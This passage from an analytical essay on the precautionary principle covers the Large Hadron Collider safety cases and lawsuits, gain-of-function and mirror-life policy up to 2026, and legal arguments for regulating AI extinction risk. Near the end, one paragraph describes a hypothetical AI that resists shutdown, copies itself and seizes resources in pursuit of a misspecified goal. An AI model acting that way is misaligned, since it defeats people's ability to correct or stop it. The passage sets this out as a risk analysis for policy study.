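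Manson objected to what he called the "catastrophe principle", under which the bare possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. An oil-eating microbe could conceivably mutate and poison the oceans, but without it, the oil could conceivably breed something even worse. Since both outcomes are possible, the principle would require a regulator both to ban the microbe and to release it. Unlike Sunstein's paralysis objection, which relies on the real side effects of regulation, Manson's requires only that someone can imagine a catastrophe on each side.

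Some defenders of precaution accept the comparison with Pascal. Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, uses a parallel argument to persuade people who doubt the models that predict a global catastrophe and are unmoved by appeals to duty. But anyone who reasons this way is vulnerable to *Pascal's mugging*, in which an unarmed mugger promises a reward, or threatens a harm, so large that even a minute chance of its being real seems to justify handing over the wallet. Whether this objection matters for a particular technology depends on the probabilities involved. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses it for AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

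Equal and opposite catastrophes cancel out only when there is no evidence for either. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way it could, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to. In the microbe case, two experts have a reason to expect it to spread, and nobody has a comparable reason to expect a catastrophe from leaving it in the laboratory. The wager objection therefore works against a precautionary principle that requires no evidence, but not against one that requires a modest amount.

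### Treating small probabilities as zero

Another response to Pascal's mugging is to set a *de minimis* probability, below which officials treat a risk as zero. American regulators often do this for chemicals, treating a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer as negligible. People have limited time and money, and almost everyone ignores risks of this size in daily life. Stefánsson points out that without such a threshold, a precautionary rule could let the tiniest increase in the chance of catastrophe outweigh any benefit.

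A probability threshold that makes sense for one person's risk of cancer is harder to justify for the risk of extinction. If everyone alive has a one-in-a-million chance of getting cancer from a chemical, about 8,000 people will get it. If there is a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, most likely nobody will die, but the expected number of deaths is also about 8,000, not counting future generations. A government that applies the threshold might spend a great deal to reduce a risk just above it but would spend nothing on one just below it.

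Dividing a risk into parts can also bring it below the threshold. A research programme with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe might consist of 2,000 experiments, each with a chance of about one in two million. If regulators ignore any risk below one in a million, they will approve every experiment and never consider the programme's total risk. An analyst can do the same with a single experiment by splitting the disaster into many separate scenarios, each very unlikely.

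Applying the threshold to the whole programme works when one organisation runs all the experiments, but not when hundreds of laboratories in different countries each do a few. Regulators would then have to assess all those activities together, which is Stefánsson's objection to limits on total risk. A de minimis rule is therefore a sensible way to save time on isolated risks but a poor one for activities that many people will repeat.

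### When the estimate may be wrong

A numerical threshold also requires a number that people can trust. Ord and colleagues argue that very low estimates usually cannot be taken at face value, because experts who calculate the chance of a disaster are calculating it on the assumption that their own argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

P(X|A) is the chance of the catastrophe (X) if the argument is sound (A), and P(X|¬A) is the chance if the argument is flawed.

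Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the overall chance of catastrophe, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be much more likely that the report was flawed than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

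Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into three kinds. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without knowing that radioactivity heats it. The theory can be right but the model too simple. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers ignored reactions involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Finally, the calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

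Such mistakes are common enough to matter. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists may make fewer mistakes than biomedical researchers, but not every serious mistake leads to a retraction.

The method's weak point is the chance it assigns to catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest figure to estimate. In the example, nearly all of the final risk comes from setting this chance at one in 1,000. If it were one in a billion, the total would stay at about one in a billion whether or not the report was flawed. The formula shows that a very low estimate may be misleading, but a flawed safety argument does not make a technology dangerous, so whether the threat is serious still depends on the independent reasons for fearing it.

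The argument also applies to itself, since it too could be mistaken. Ord and colleagues reply that even someone who gives it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million. A more practical response is to look for a second safety argument that does not rely on the first, because the case for safety would then fail only if both arguments did.

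### The fears about the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around on the French-Swiss border, was the test case for these arguments. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built it to smash protons together at about seven times the energy of its nearest rival. Critics feared several ways in which a collision might destroy the Earth:

- It might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet from within.
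- It might create a *strangelet*, a clump of a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself.
- It might create a *magnetic monopole*, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, that started a runaway reaction.
- It might tip the vacuum of space into a lower energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light.

The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, particles from space that have been striking the Earth at very high energies for billions of years. According to KIT, a technical university in Karlsruhe, nature has already caused as many collisions on Earth as about a million experiments like the collider's would. The comparison is imperfect because anything a cosmic ray creates moves fast and may pass through the planet, while two beams that meet head-on can create something slow enough to stay on Earth.

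Ord and colleagues describe another gap in the reasoning, this one in the safety case for an older collider on Long Island. The case relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies. In 2005 Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. The collider had already been running for five years by the time they corrected for this, though they still put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

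The case against dangerous black holes changed more than once. The legal scholar Eric Johnson traces the changes in *The Black Hole Case* (2009):

| Year | Reason for thinking black holes were no danger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | No collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make one | In 2001 theorists showed that the new collider might, if space has extra dimensions |
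| 2003 | Any black hole would evaporate almost at once | In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it |
| 2008 | A black hole would grow too slowly to matter, or else similar ones would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see | The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed this, and the physicists behind it answered some of his points |

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made the 2008 argument. A CERN safety group made up of Ellis, Giudice and colleagues relied on their work to review all four fears and found no risk.

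Johnson sees the shifting arguments as a reason for doubt, because later work undermined assurances that scientists had given confidently. Ord and colleagues are more impressed by the 2008 paper, because each of its arguments still works if the previous one fails. Black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and those created by cosmic rays would then already have stopped inside the Earth. If that is wrong too, the survival of the dense stars limits how dangerous they could be. A good safety case needs this kind of backup, but it doesn't excuse the misplaced confidence of 1999, and Ord and colleagues thought the 2008 report should not be the last word.

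The collider has done no such damage since its first collisions in late 2009. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because in one scenario in the 2008 paper a black hole would take about 300,000 years to consume the Earth.

### What the courts required

Opponents sued in several countries. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has immunity there, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in a short email that gave no reasons. Courts in the United States and Germany gave fuller answers.

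In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the federal district court in Hawaii to stop the collider until the American government had prepared an environmental impact statement. They also relied on Europe's precautionary principle, but Judge Helen Gillmor rejected that part of the claim because the principle was not part of American law. The duty to prepare an impact statement covers only major federal actions. The government had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote at CERN, so the judge found that the project was not a major federal action and that she had no jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists" but belonged in politics.

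The appeal court considered whether Wagner had the right to sue. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), a claimant must show a "credible threat of harm", that the defendant's actions caused it, and that winning the case would be likely to help. Wagner failed on every point. He had alleged only "potential adverse consequences", which the judges treated as speculative fear. The American government did not control the collider, so an order against it would not have stopped the experiments. The judges did not examine the physics or say how likely the end of the world must be for the threat to be credible.

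The German claimant, who lived about 220 kilometres from the collider, said the planet might have less than five years left. She wanted Germany, as a member of CERN, to press for the collider to run at lower energies until experiments had disproved her warning. She relied on her constitutional right to life and physical integrity, which the state has a duty to protect. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear her complaint in February 2010.

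In BVerfG (2010), the court begins with a strict standard for the state. As under the old German rule about dangers, the probability required falls as the possible harm grows. If a scientific project might cause a disaster of "apocalyptic" scale, the current state of science and technology must practically exclude that outcome. If scientists are discussing an intelligible way for such a disaster to happen, or cannot entirely rule one out, the state must take precautions and end any involvement of its own in the project.

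This comes close to a strong precautionary principle, but a claimant first has to give a coherent account of the danger. Under BVerfG, that means:

- engaging with the arguments against the warning, at an adequate level of expertise;
- not relying on ideas that contradict the established knowledge of the field;
- not inventing a causal story for the occasion that nobody can test independently;
- not simply demanding that the state disprove the warning.

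The claimant did not meet these requirements. Some of her supporting ideas were unpublished and not worked out even in outline. The broadcaster SBS reported that the court found she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen. The judges held that the size of the alleged disaster did not excuse this, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by inventing a suitable warning. Some uncertainty always remains at the limits of knowledge, and everyone in a technological society has to live with it.

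German law therefore requires a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, but the same quality of argument. This answers Pascal's mugger well, since he cannot supply a mechanism for his threat, however large he makes it. But the court also left it to the government to weigh the scientific opinions, and the government had relied on the majority of physicists. If that majority had shared a mistake, the court would not have detected it with this test.

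### Johnson's proposal

Johnson wants judges to look for such a mistake without having to settle the physics. In his view they cannot just trust the experts, because nearly all the people qualified to judge the collider's safety had an interest in its running. Nor can they stop every experiment that they don't understand. They can, however, judge how likely the experts are to be wrong, and he suggests four things to examine:

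- whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly;
- how many steps, assumptions and uncertain observations the safety case depends on;
- whether group loyalty or wishful thinking has discouraged doubts;
- whether the people who gave the assurance stood to gain from it.

This would use skills that judges already have, such as questioning witnesses and making organisations hand over documents. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson adds that a court should compare what scientists say about safety with what they say elsewhere. For example, the physicist Don Lincoln wrote that nobody knows how gravity works on the smallest scales, but he also wrote that the collider posed "precisely zero risk".

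This examination reflects badly on CERN. All five members of its 2008 safety group worked in its theory division. Mangano was one of them, and Giddings was due to take up a visiting post at CERN. John Ellis, another member, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". CERN's chief scientist said that officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. Johnson compares the review to a drug company asking its own employees to certify a new medicine. But he does not conclude that the collider was dangerous, and he leaves the decision on whether to stop it to a judge with full access to the evidence.

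The proposal addresses a weakness in both court decisions. But bias in an assurance of safety removes a reason to feel safe without, by itself, giving a reason to be afraid. Critics can also be biased, and in any narrow field most experts will depend on it for their living. If that dependence were enough to stop an experiment, almost nobody could do advanced research. A judge who finds the assurance unreliable could instead order an independent review, ideally with one team assessing the risk and another trying to prove the experiment dangerous.

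### Plausibility, probability and credibility

These cases and arguments contain three standards for deciding when a catastrophe counts. The German court required a scientifically plausible account of how it could happen, much as *Pfizer* excludes "purely hypothetical" risks. A de minimis rule requires a probability above some threshold. Johnson would ask whether the people giving the safety assurance are credible.

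Each standard concerns a different part of Ord and colleagues' formula. The probability in a safety report is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The credibility of the report's authors affects the chance that the argument is flawed, and the plausibility of the feared mechanism affects the chance of disaster if it is flawed.

If conflicts of interest raise the chance that the report in the earlier example is flawed from one in 1,000 to one in 10, the total risk rises from about one in a million to about one in 10,000. But this assumes that disaster still has a one-in-1,000 chance if the report is flawed. If the feared mechanism is nonsense, that chance is far lower, and the report's credibility hardly matters.

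Plausibility is therefore the best standard to apply first. A claimant can meet it without pointing to a past disaster, so it can cover a catastrophe that would be the first of its kind. Dangers that nobody has thought of yet, such as the damage that hairspray was doing to the ozone layer in 1960, would still fail it. The standard is also crude, because a plausible mechanism's chance of causing a disaster may be one in 10 or one in 10 million.

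Officials still need at least a rough probability to decide how much to give up for safety. Publishing the number also lets outsiders challenge it. A review for the Long Island collider originally put the risk of destroying the Earth, under one set of assumptions, at no more than one in 5,000, and called this a comfortable margin. Given the world population at the time, that limit allowed for about 1.2 million expected deaths. After the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the review, a revised version lowered the limit to one in 50,000 and dropped the judgment about what was acceptable. Johnson reports that physicists then learned to keep probabilities out of the debate about CERN's collider, which made their assurances harder to challenge.

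Officials should then decide how far to rely on the estimate by judging how credible it is. They can give a low estimate considerable weight if independent teams reach similar results by different methods. If the only estimate comes from people whose careers depend on the project, officials should allow for a risk much higher than the estimate until someone else has checked it. This could delay a safe experiment by a year or two, but that is a small loss when the experiment can wait, as the collider could.

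## Dangerous pathogen research and engineered pandemics

Some virologists study how a virus might become more dangerous to people. They hope to spot the next pandemic early and have a vaccine ready, but a laboratory accident could start the pandemic they are trying to prevent. Both sides in the dispute therefore claim to be the cautious one. Opponents want to stop the work until someone shows that it is safe, and supporters answer that stopping it would leave everyone unprepared for a virus that may evolve anyway.

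More evidence supports these fears than supported those about the Large Hadron Collider. Laboratory workers catch the diseases they study, and research may already have caused one pandemic. The 1977 pandemic influenza strain was nearly identical to strains from the early 1950s, so many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Giving up the research could also lead to deaths, which nobody seriously claimed about giving up the collider.

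### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists first faced this problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, all scientists complied, although no law required them to.

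The committee also called for an international meeting. It took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The participants replaced the halt with graded precautions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* divides experiments into four levels of estimated risk and assigns each level a set of laboratory precautions.

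| Estimated risk | What the experiment might produce | Main physical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be minimal | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | New organisms that should be no more harmful or harder to treat | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | An organism with a significant potential to cause disease or disrupt ecosystems | Gloves, filters and air pressure that keeps air from flowing out |
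| High | An organism that could do severe damage | Air locks, showers and changes of clothing |

Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to postpone a few experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the scale into guidelines for its grant holders. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement in places, but NIH relaxed them in 1978 and several times afterwards as evidence about the risks accumulated. In one test, researchers in a maximum-containment laboratory found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt from review. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes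 replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural pathogens, and require less paperwork for low-risk work.

The evidence threshold in 1974 was very low. Nobody had fallen ill, and the fears rested on theory, so a court applying *Pfizer* might well have called them hypothetical. But the harm could have been serious, and the precautions only delayed a few experiments by about seven months and then required containment that matched the estimated risk. Researchers then bore the burden of proof in practice, because an experiment stayed under the stricter rules until tests justified looser ones.

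Scientists were able to relax the rules because they could safely test many of the feared hazards in sealed rooms. Such tests cannot show how well a pandemic virus would spread among people, which is the most important question about it.

### The bird flu experiments

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread between people more easily. Both produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in flu research. Work that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent is called *gain-of-function* research.

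In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out details that might help someone recreate the viruses. The next month, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and the journals published both.

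Supporters of gain-of-function research expect it to help scientists predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and develop other countermeasures (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). If health officials know which changes make bird flu dangerous, they can watch for those changes in poultry. Critics reply that safer research would do more for both surveillance and vaccines. They also doubt that a change found in one laboratory strain reliably signals danger in others.

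The case for precaution is easy to make if critics are right that alternatives can replace the dangerous experiments, because the world then loses little by giving them up. Otherwise, a ban could also contribute to a pandemic, and the choice depends on how likely a laboratory accident is to start one.

### Two estimates of the same risk

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated this risk for work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus:

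1. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four infections among their staff in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or roughly 0.2% per laboratory per year.
2. Simulations of outbreaks suggested a 5% to 60% chance that one such infection would spread widely.
3. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% that a laboratory starts a pandemic in any given year.
4. In the worst case, about a third of humanity would catch the virus and 60% of them would die, which is about 1.4 billion people.

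By one estimate, each year of dangerous pathogen research in a single laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. By the same estimate, ten laboratories working for ten years would together have a 1% to 10% chance of starting a pandemic.

In a 2015 reply, Fouchier estimated less than one pandemic in 33 billion years of work. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure, one in 10,000 per year, is more than three million times as high.

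The two sides disagree about the chance that a worker is infected and passes the virus on. Lipsitch and Inglesby based their estimate on the record of many laboratories. Fouchier argued that this record did not apply to his own laboratory, which had extra safeguards such as sealed cabinets, vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone exposed. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each safeguard.

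This argument has some merit, since none of the four American infections involved a virus, and a laboratory built for one dangerous project should be safer than average. But multiplying the reductions assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure will not report it, so neither isolation nor early treatment can help. There are also few data on how much each safeguard reduces the risk.

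Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed safety reports applies here. Suppose Fouchier's calculation has a one-in-1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and that the true risk in that case is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure. The overall risk is then about one in 10 million per year, roughly 3,300 times Fouchier's estimate. This is still 1,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure, so doubts about Fouchier's estimate do not show that theirs is right. Their estimate is also uncertain because four infections are a small sample, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people or may have become less deadly.

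The two estimates lead to opposite decisions. Under Fouchier's estimate, even a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would add only about 0.04 expected deaths per year of work, so almost any benefit would justify the research. Under Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, a laboratory would have to save at least 2,000 lives a year on average to offset the expected deaths. Neither estimate includes the chance that someone uses the published results to deliberately cause a pandemic.

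### American policy since 2014

In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent or more transmissible in mammals. During the pause, consultants quantified the risks in a long assessment but could describe the benefits only qualitatively. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such projects one by one.

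Over the next few years, the department's panel reviewed only a handful of projects. Critics thought too many risky ones never reached it. The Covid-19 pandemic made the question far more political, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy that required both the researcher's institution and the funding department to approve the most dangerous category of research.

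This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for what the order called "dangerous gain-of-function research" and announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would suspend existing projects. The September deadline passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had been advising NIH on the drafts, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

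The replacement policy arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) moves from review to prohibition.

| | Harm threshold | Evidence threshold | Remedy | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 review | A pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent | Researchers can reasonably expect the project to create or use an enhanced version of one | Review before funding | Reviewers had to be satisfied that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work as well |
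| 2024 policy, stricter category | Similar spread, but moderate to severe disease is enough | Researchers can reasonably expect the project to enhance such a pathogen | Review by the institution and the department | Much the same |
| 2026 policy | Substantial damage to health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment | A "substantial risk" that the project achieves one of seven outcomes | No federal funding | Researchers must attest in writing whether their work might qualify |

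The seven outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, increasing its resistance to vaccines or drugs, and reviving an extinct agent. Before an agency can fund a project that might produce one of these outcomes, an independent body must find that the project falls outside the prohibited category.

The policy also contains something like a de minimis rule, which excludes outcomes that experts would consider "technically possible, but highly unlikely". This rule applies only to the experiment's result, such as a more transmissible virus. Any resulting damage to society only has to be something the research "could" cause. The ban therefore covers an experiment that will almost certainly produce a dangerous virus, even if the chance of the virus escaping is as small as Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years implies.

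The harm threshold is much lower than before. Trade losses in a major farm commodity can meet it, so the same rule covers threats to billions of people and to cattle exports. Under a footnote, officials should also weigh any contribution to new medicines or vaccines against the possible damage. It is unclear how large a benefit would take a project out of the prohibited category.

ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary of the policy, calls it "a single, clear standard", but scientists disagree. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction, says that Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, worries the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

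The penalties make that fear reasonable. A researcher who gives a false assurance that a project is harmless, or overlooks a danger that emerges during the work, can lose federal funding for up to five years. The review body may audit up to a quarter of these assurances. There is no comparable penalty for abandoning a useful experiment, so researchers who are unsure will probably choose another subject, leaving no record of what they might have found.

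The suspensions already show some of the drawbacks of restricting research. Huxiu counts 40 projects halted in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the projects studied antibodies. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026), infectious disease experts argue that such limits will leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks.

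These projects cannot restart until their funding agencies explain how they will apply the policy. The policy sets the deadline for this at 120 days in one place and 180 in another, which means either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, contains no such guidance from NIH. By then some of the projects had been waiting for well over a year, about twice as long as the Asilomar moratorium lasted. A temporary halt is much easier to defend if someone uses the time to find out which projects are safe.

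### Rules that cover private laboratories

The American ban is a condition of federal funding. A university that takes federal money must also look for and report dangerous research funded by others, but a company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law.

European law regulates laboratory work regardless of who funds it. Under a 2009 EU directive on the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, users must assess each project in advance and place it in one of four risk classes, an approach similar to the one taken at Asilomar. Work in the two highest classes needs official consent. If the class is in doubt, the stricter protective measures apply until the user has enough evidence to convince the authorities that less strict measures are enough. The laboratory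 therefore bears the burden of proof, but only on the level of containment.

The directive covers how to contain an organism and largely leaves aside whether the experiment is worth doing. Fouchier had Dutch permits for his work. When the Dutch government intervened, it used EU export controls, which exist mainly to stop the spread of weapons, and told him he needed a licence to send his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one, and in 2013 a Dutch court ruled that he had needed it.

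The United States rejects the precautionary principle but has banned funding for experiments that the European Union would license, even though an EU treaty includes the principle. The American rule is stricter for the work it covers, but a privately funded laboratory faces tighter control in the Netherlands.

Treaties add little. The Cartagena Protocol does not apply its advance consent procedure to organisms shipped for contained use if the shipment meets the importing country's standards. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing or keeping biological agents that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. It allows research intended to produce a vaccine, however likely an accident is.

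### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same versions, with "right-handed" building blocks for DNA and "left-handed" ones for proteins. A *mirror organism* would be built entirely from the opposite versions. None exists, but scientists might be able to make one in the next 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026).

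In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against trying to create mirror bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 2024). They argued that because immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, a mirror bacterium might go unnoticed in people, animals and plants. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many other predators might be unable to digest it. If it escaped, it could spread through ecosystems like an invasive species with few natural enemies. In the worst case, which the scientists "cannot rule out", it would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

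They admit that the analysis is uncertain, but experiments support some steps in the argument. Mirror proteins resist the cutting that immune cells use to recognise foreign material, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. The Council had similar evidence in *Pfizer*, where studies supported one step and reasoning supplied the rest. The argument about mirror bacteria relies more heavily on reasoning, because nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without building one.

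Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues argue that it could still find enough to eat, because many bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and these are common enough in the environment and inside living bodies. Genetic safeguards could make the bacterium depend on a chemical found only in laboratories, but it might evolve to survive without the chemical, or someone else could deliberately remove the safeguard.

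Under the proposed rule, mirror organisms should not be created "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to build one. Funders should refuse to pay for such work, and governments should prevent anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. Research on individual mirror molecules, some of which may become long-lasting drugs, should continue without new restrictions, as should most work on synthetic cells.

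A strong rule is easier to justify for mirror bacteria than for bird flu because little would be lost by giving them up. Mirror bacteria might help to manufacture mirror molecules, but chemists have other ways to make those. Nobody needs the bacteria to prepare for a natural threat either, since evolution cannot produce them from existing life. The case fits Gardiner's conditions for maximin unusually well, provided that the worst case is realistic. The ban could also be reversed, and researchers could learn more in the meantime by testing how mirror molecules affect the immune system.

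The warning also does well on Johnson's test of credibility. Some of its authors had spent years working towards mirror life, as two of them recall in Think Global Health, and were arguing against their own projects. This removes one common reason for distrust, though it doesn't make them right about the biology.

Scientists agree more about the danger of mirror life than about a ban. Huxiu reports that they disagree on whether to prohibit the research at this stage. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes preventing it as harder than it looks, because the same chemistry could lead to better medicines and someone has to decide where useful research stops. A rule that bans only the finished organism may come too late, when every part is already available. Banning the parts will restrict some drug research, and the earlier in the process the ban applies, the more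 it will restrict.

The case for acting now is partly political. No company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria, and few people's careers depend on them. In ten years both may have changed, and a ban would then face opponents with something to lose, as the asbestos rules did.

Scientists discussed the warning about mirror cells at meetings in 2025, including one at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the first conference there. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against the research by September 2026.

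The United States has come closest to banning the creation of mirror organisms. A footnote in its July 2026 policy counts the "creation of mirror organisms" as dangerous gain-of-function research, which federal agencies may not fund. The footnote does not mention the mirror genes and proteins that Adamala and colleagues also wanted to stop, so a federally funded laboratory could still apply to make them. The new review body would then have to decide whether that work was too close to making the organism.

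## Whether existing law requires states to guard against extinction from AI

Governments have treated mirror life and dangerous virus research as things they may choose to fund, license or ban. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments have less choice with advanced AI, because international law already obliges them to regulate a technology that might wipe out humanity.

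The danger in question is loss of control. People might build an AI system more intelligent than themselves and give it a goal that does not quite match what they want. Whatever the goal, the system could pursue it better if it kept running, gained resources and stopped anyone from changing the goal. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. The system might therefore resist being switched off, perhaps by copying itself to other computers, and its actions might kill people as a side effect.

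The legal argument has five steps:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law.
2. It applies outside environmental law.
3. The threat of extinction from AI meets its harm and evidence thresholds.
4. Human rights law requires states to protect people's lives, even against uncertain threats.
5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

### Precaution beyond the environment

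Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is a general principle, citing the treaties that contain it, the 2011 seabed opinion, and the 2024 climate opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, under which states "must apply the precautionary approach". But the tribunal was interpreting duties about marine pollution under a particular treaty, and no international court has ruled as broadly as their argument requires, including the International Court of Justice in 2025.

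The argument would work almost as well with the weaker claim that due diligence forbids states to disregard plausible indications of a risk. However, the courts that have accepted this claim were discussing environmental harm. An AI system that killed people by shutting down hospitals and power grids might do little environmental damage, so the argument depends on whether precaution also covers other kinds of harm.

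Druzin and colleagues give two reasons to think that existing law requires states to guard against extinction from AI. The first is that the precautionary principle has already spread from pollution to food safety, chemicals and genetically modified organisms. The second is that environmental law was always about people, since the Rio Declaration puts human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development" and the Stockholm Declaration of 1972 links the environment to the right to life.

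The principle has spread, but to substances and organisms that reach people through food, air or water, which makes them fairly similar to pollution. The argument about people is too broad, because most law exists to protect people and precaution is not part of all of it. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge some contrary authority, including the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who concluded in 2007 that the principle applies only to the environment in general international law.

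There is a little practice on AI itself, which is better evidence. In a non-binding resolution in 2017, the European Parliament called for safety evaluations of AI and robots before they reach the market, "in compliance with the precautionary principle". The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* contains a much stricter rule for one use of AI. The Committee consists of independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds more than 170 countries. The Committee believes states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment "unless it has been established that their use conforms" with the right to life and other international law. This puts the burden of proof on the government that wants the weapon.

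The Committee's general comments carry weight as interpretations of the treaty, but they do not bind states, and several countries are developing autonomous weapons anyway. A resolution and a comment are weak evidence of general practice. Extending precaution to AI is a reasonable proposal for what the law should be, but states have not clearly accepted it as law.

### Whether expert disagreement counts as evidence

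Extinction would meet any threshold of harm, so the difficulty is the evidence that AI could cause it. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity at all, but argue that this is no reason to wait, because proof might come too late.

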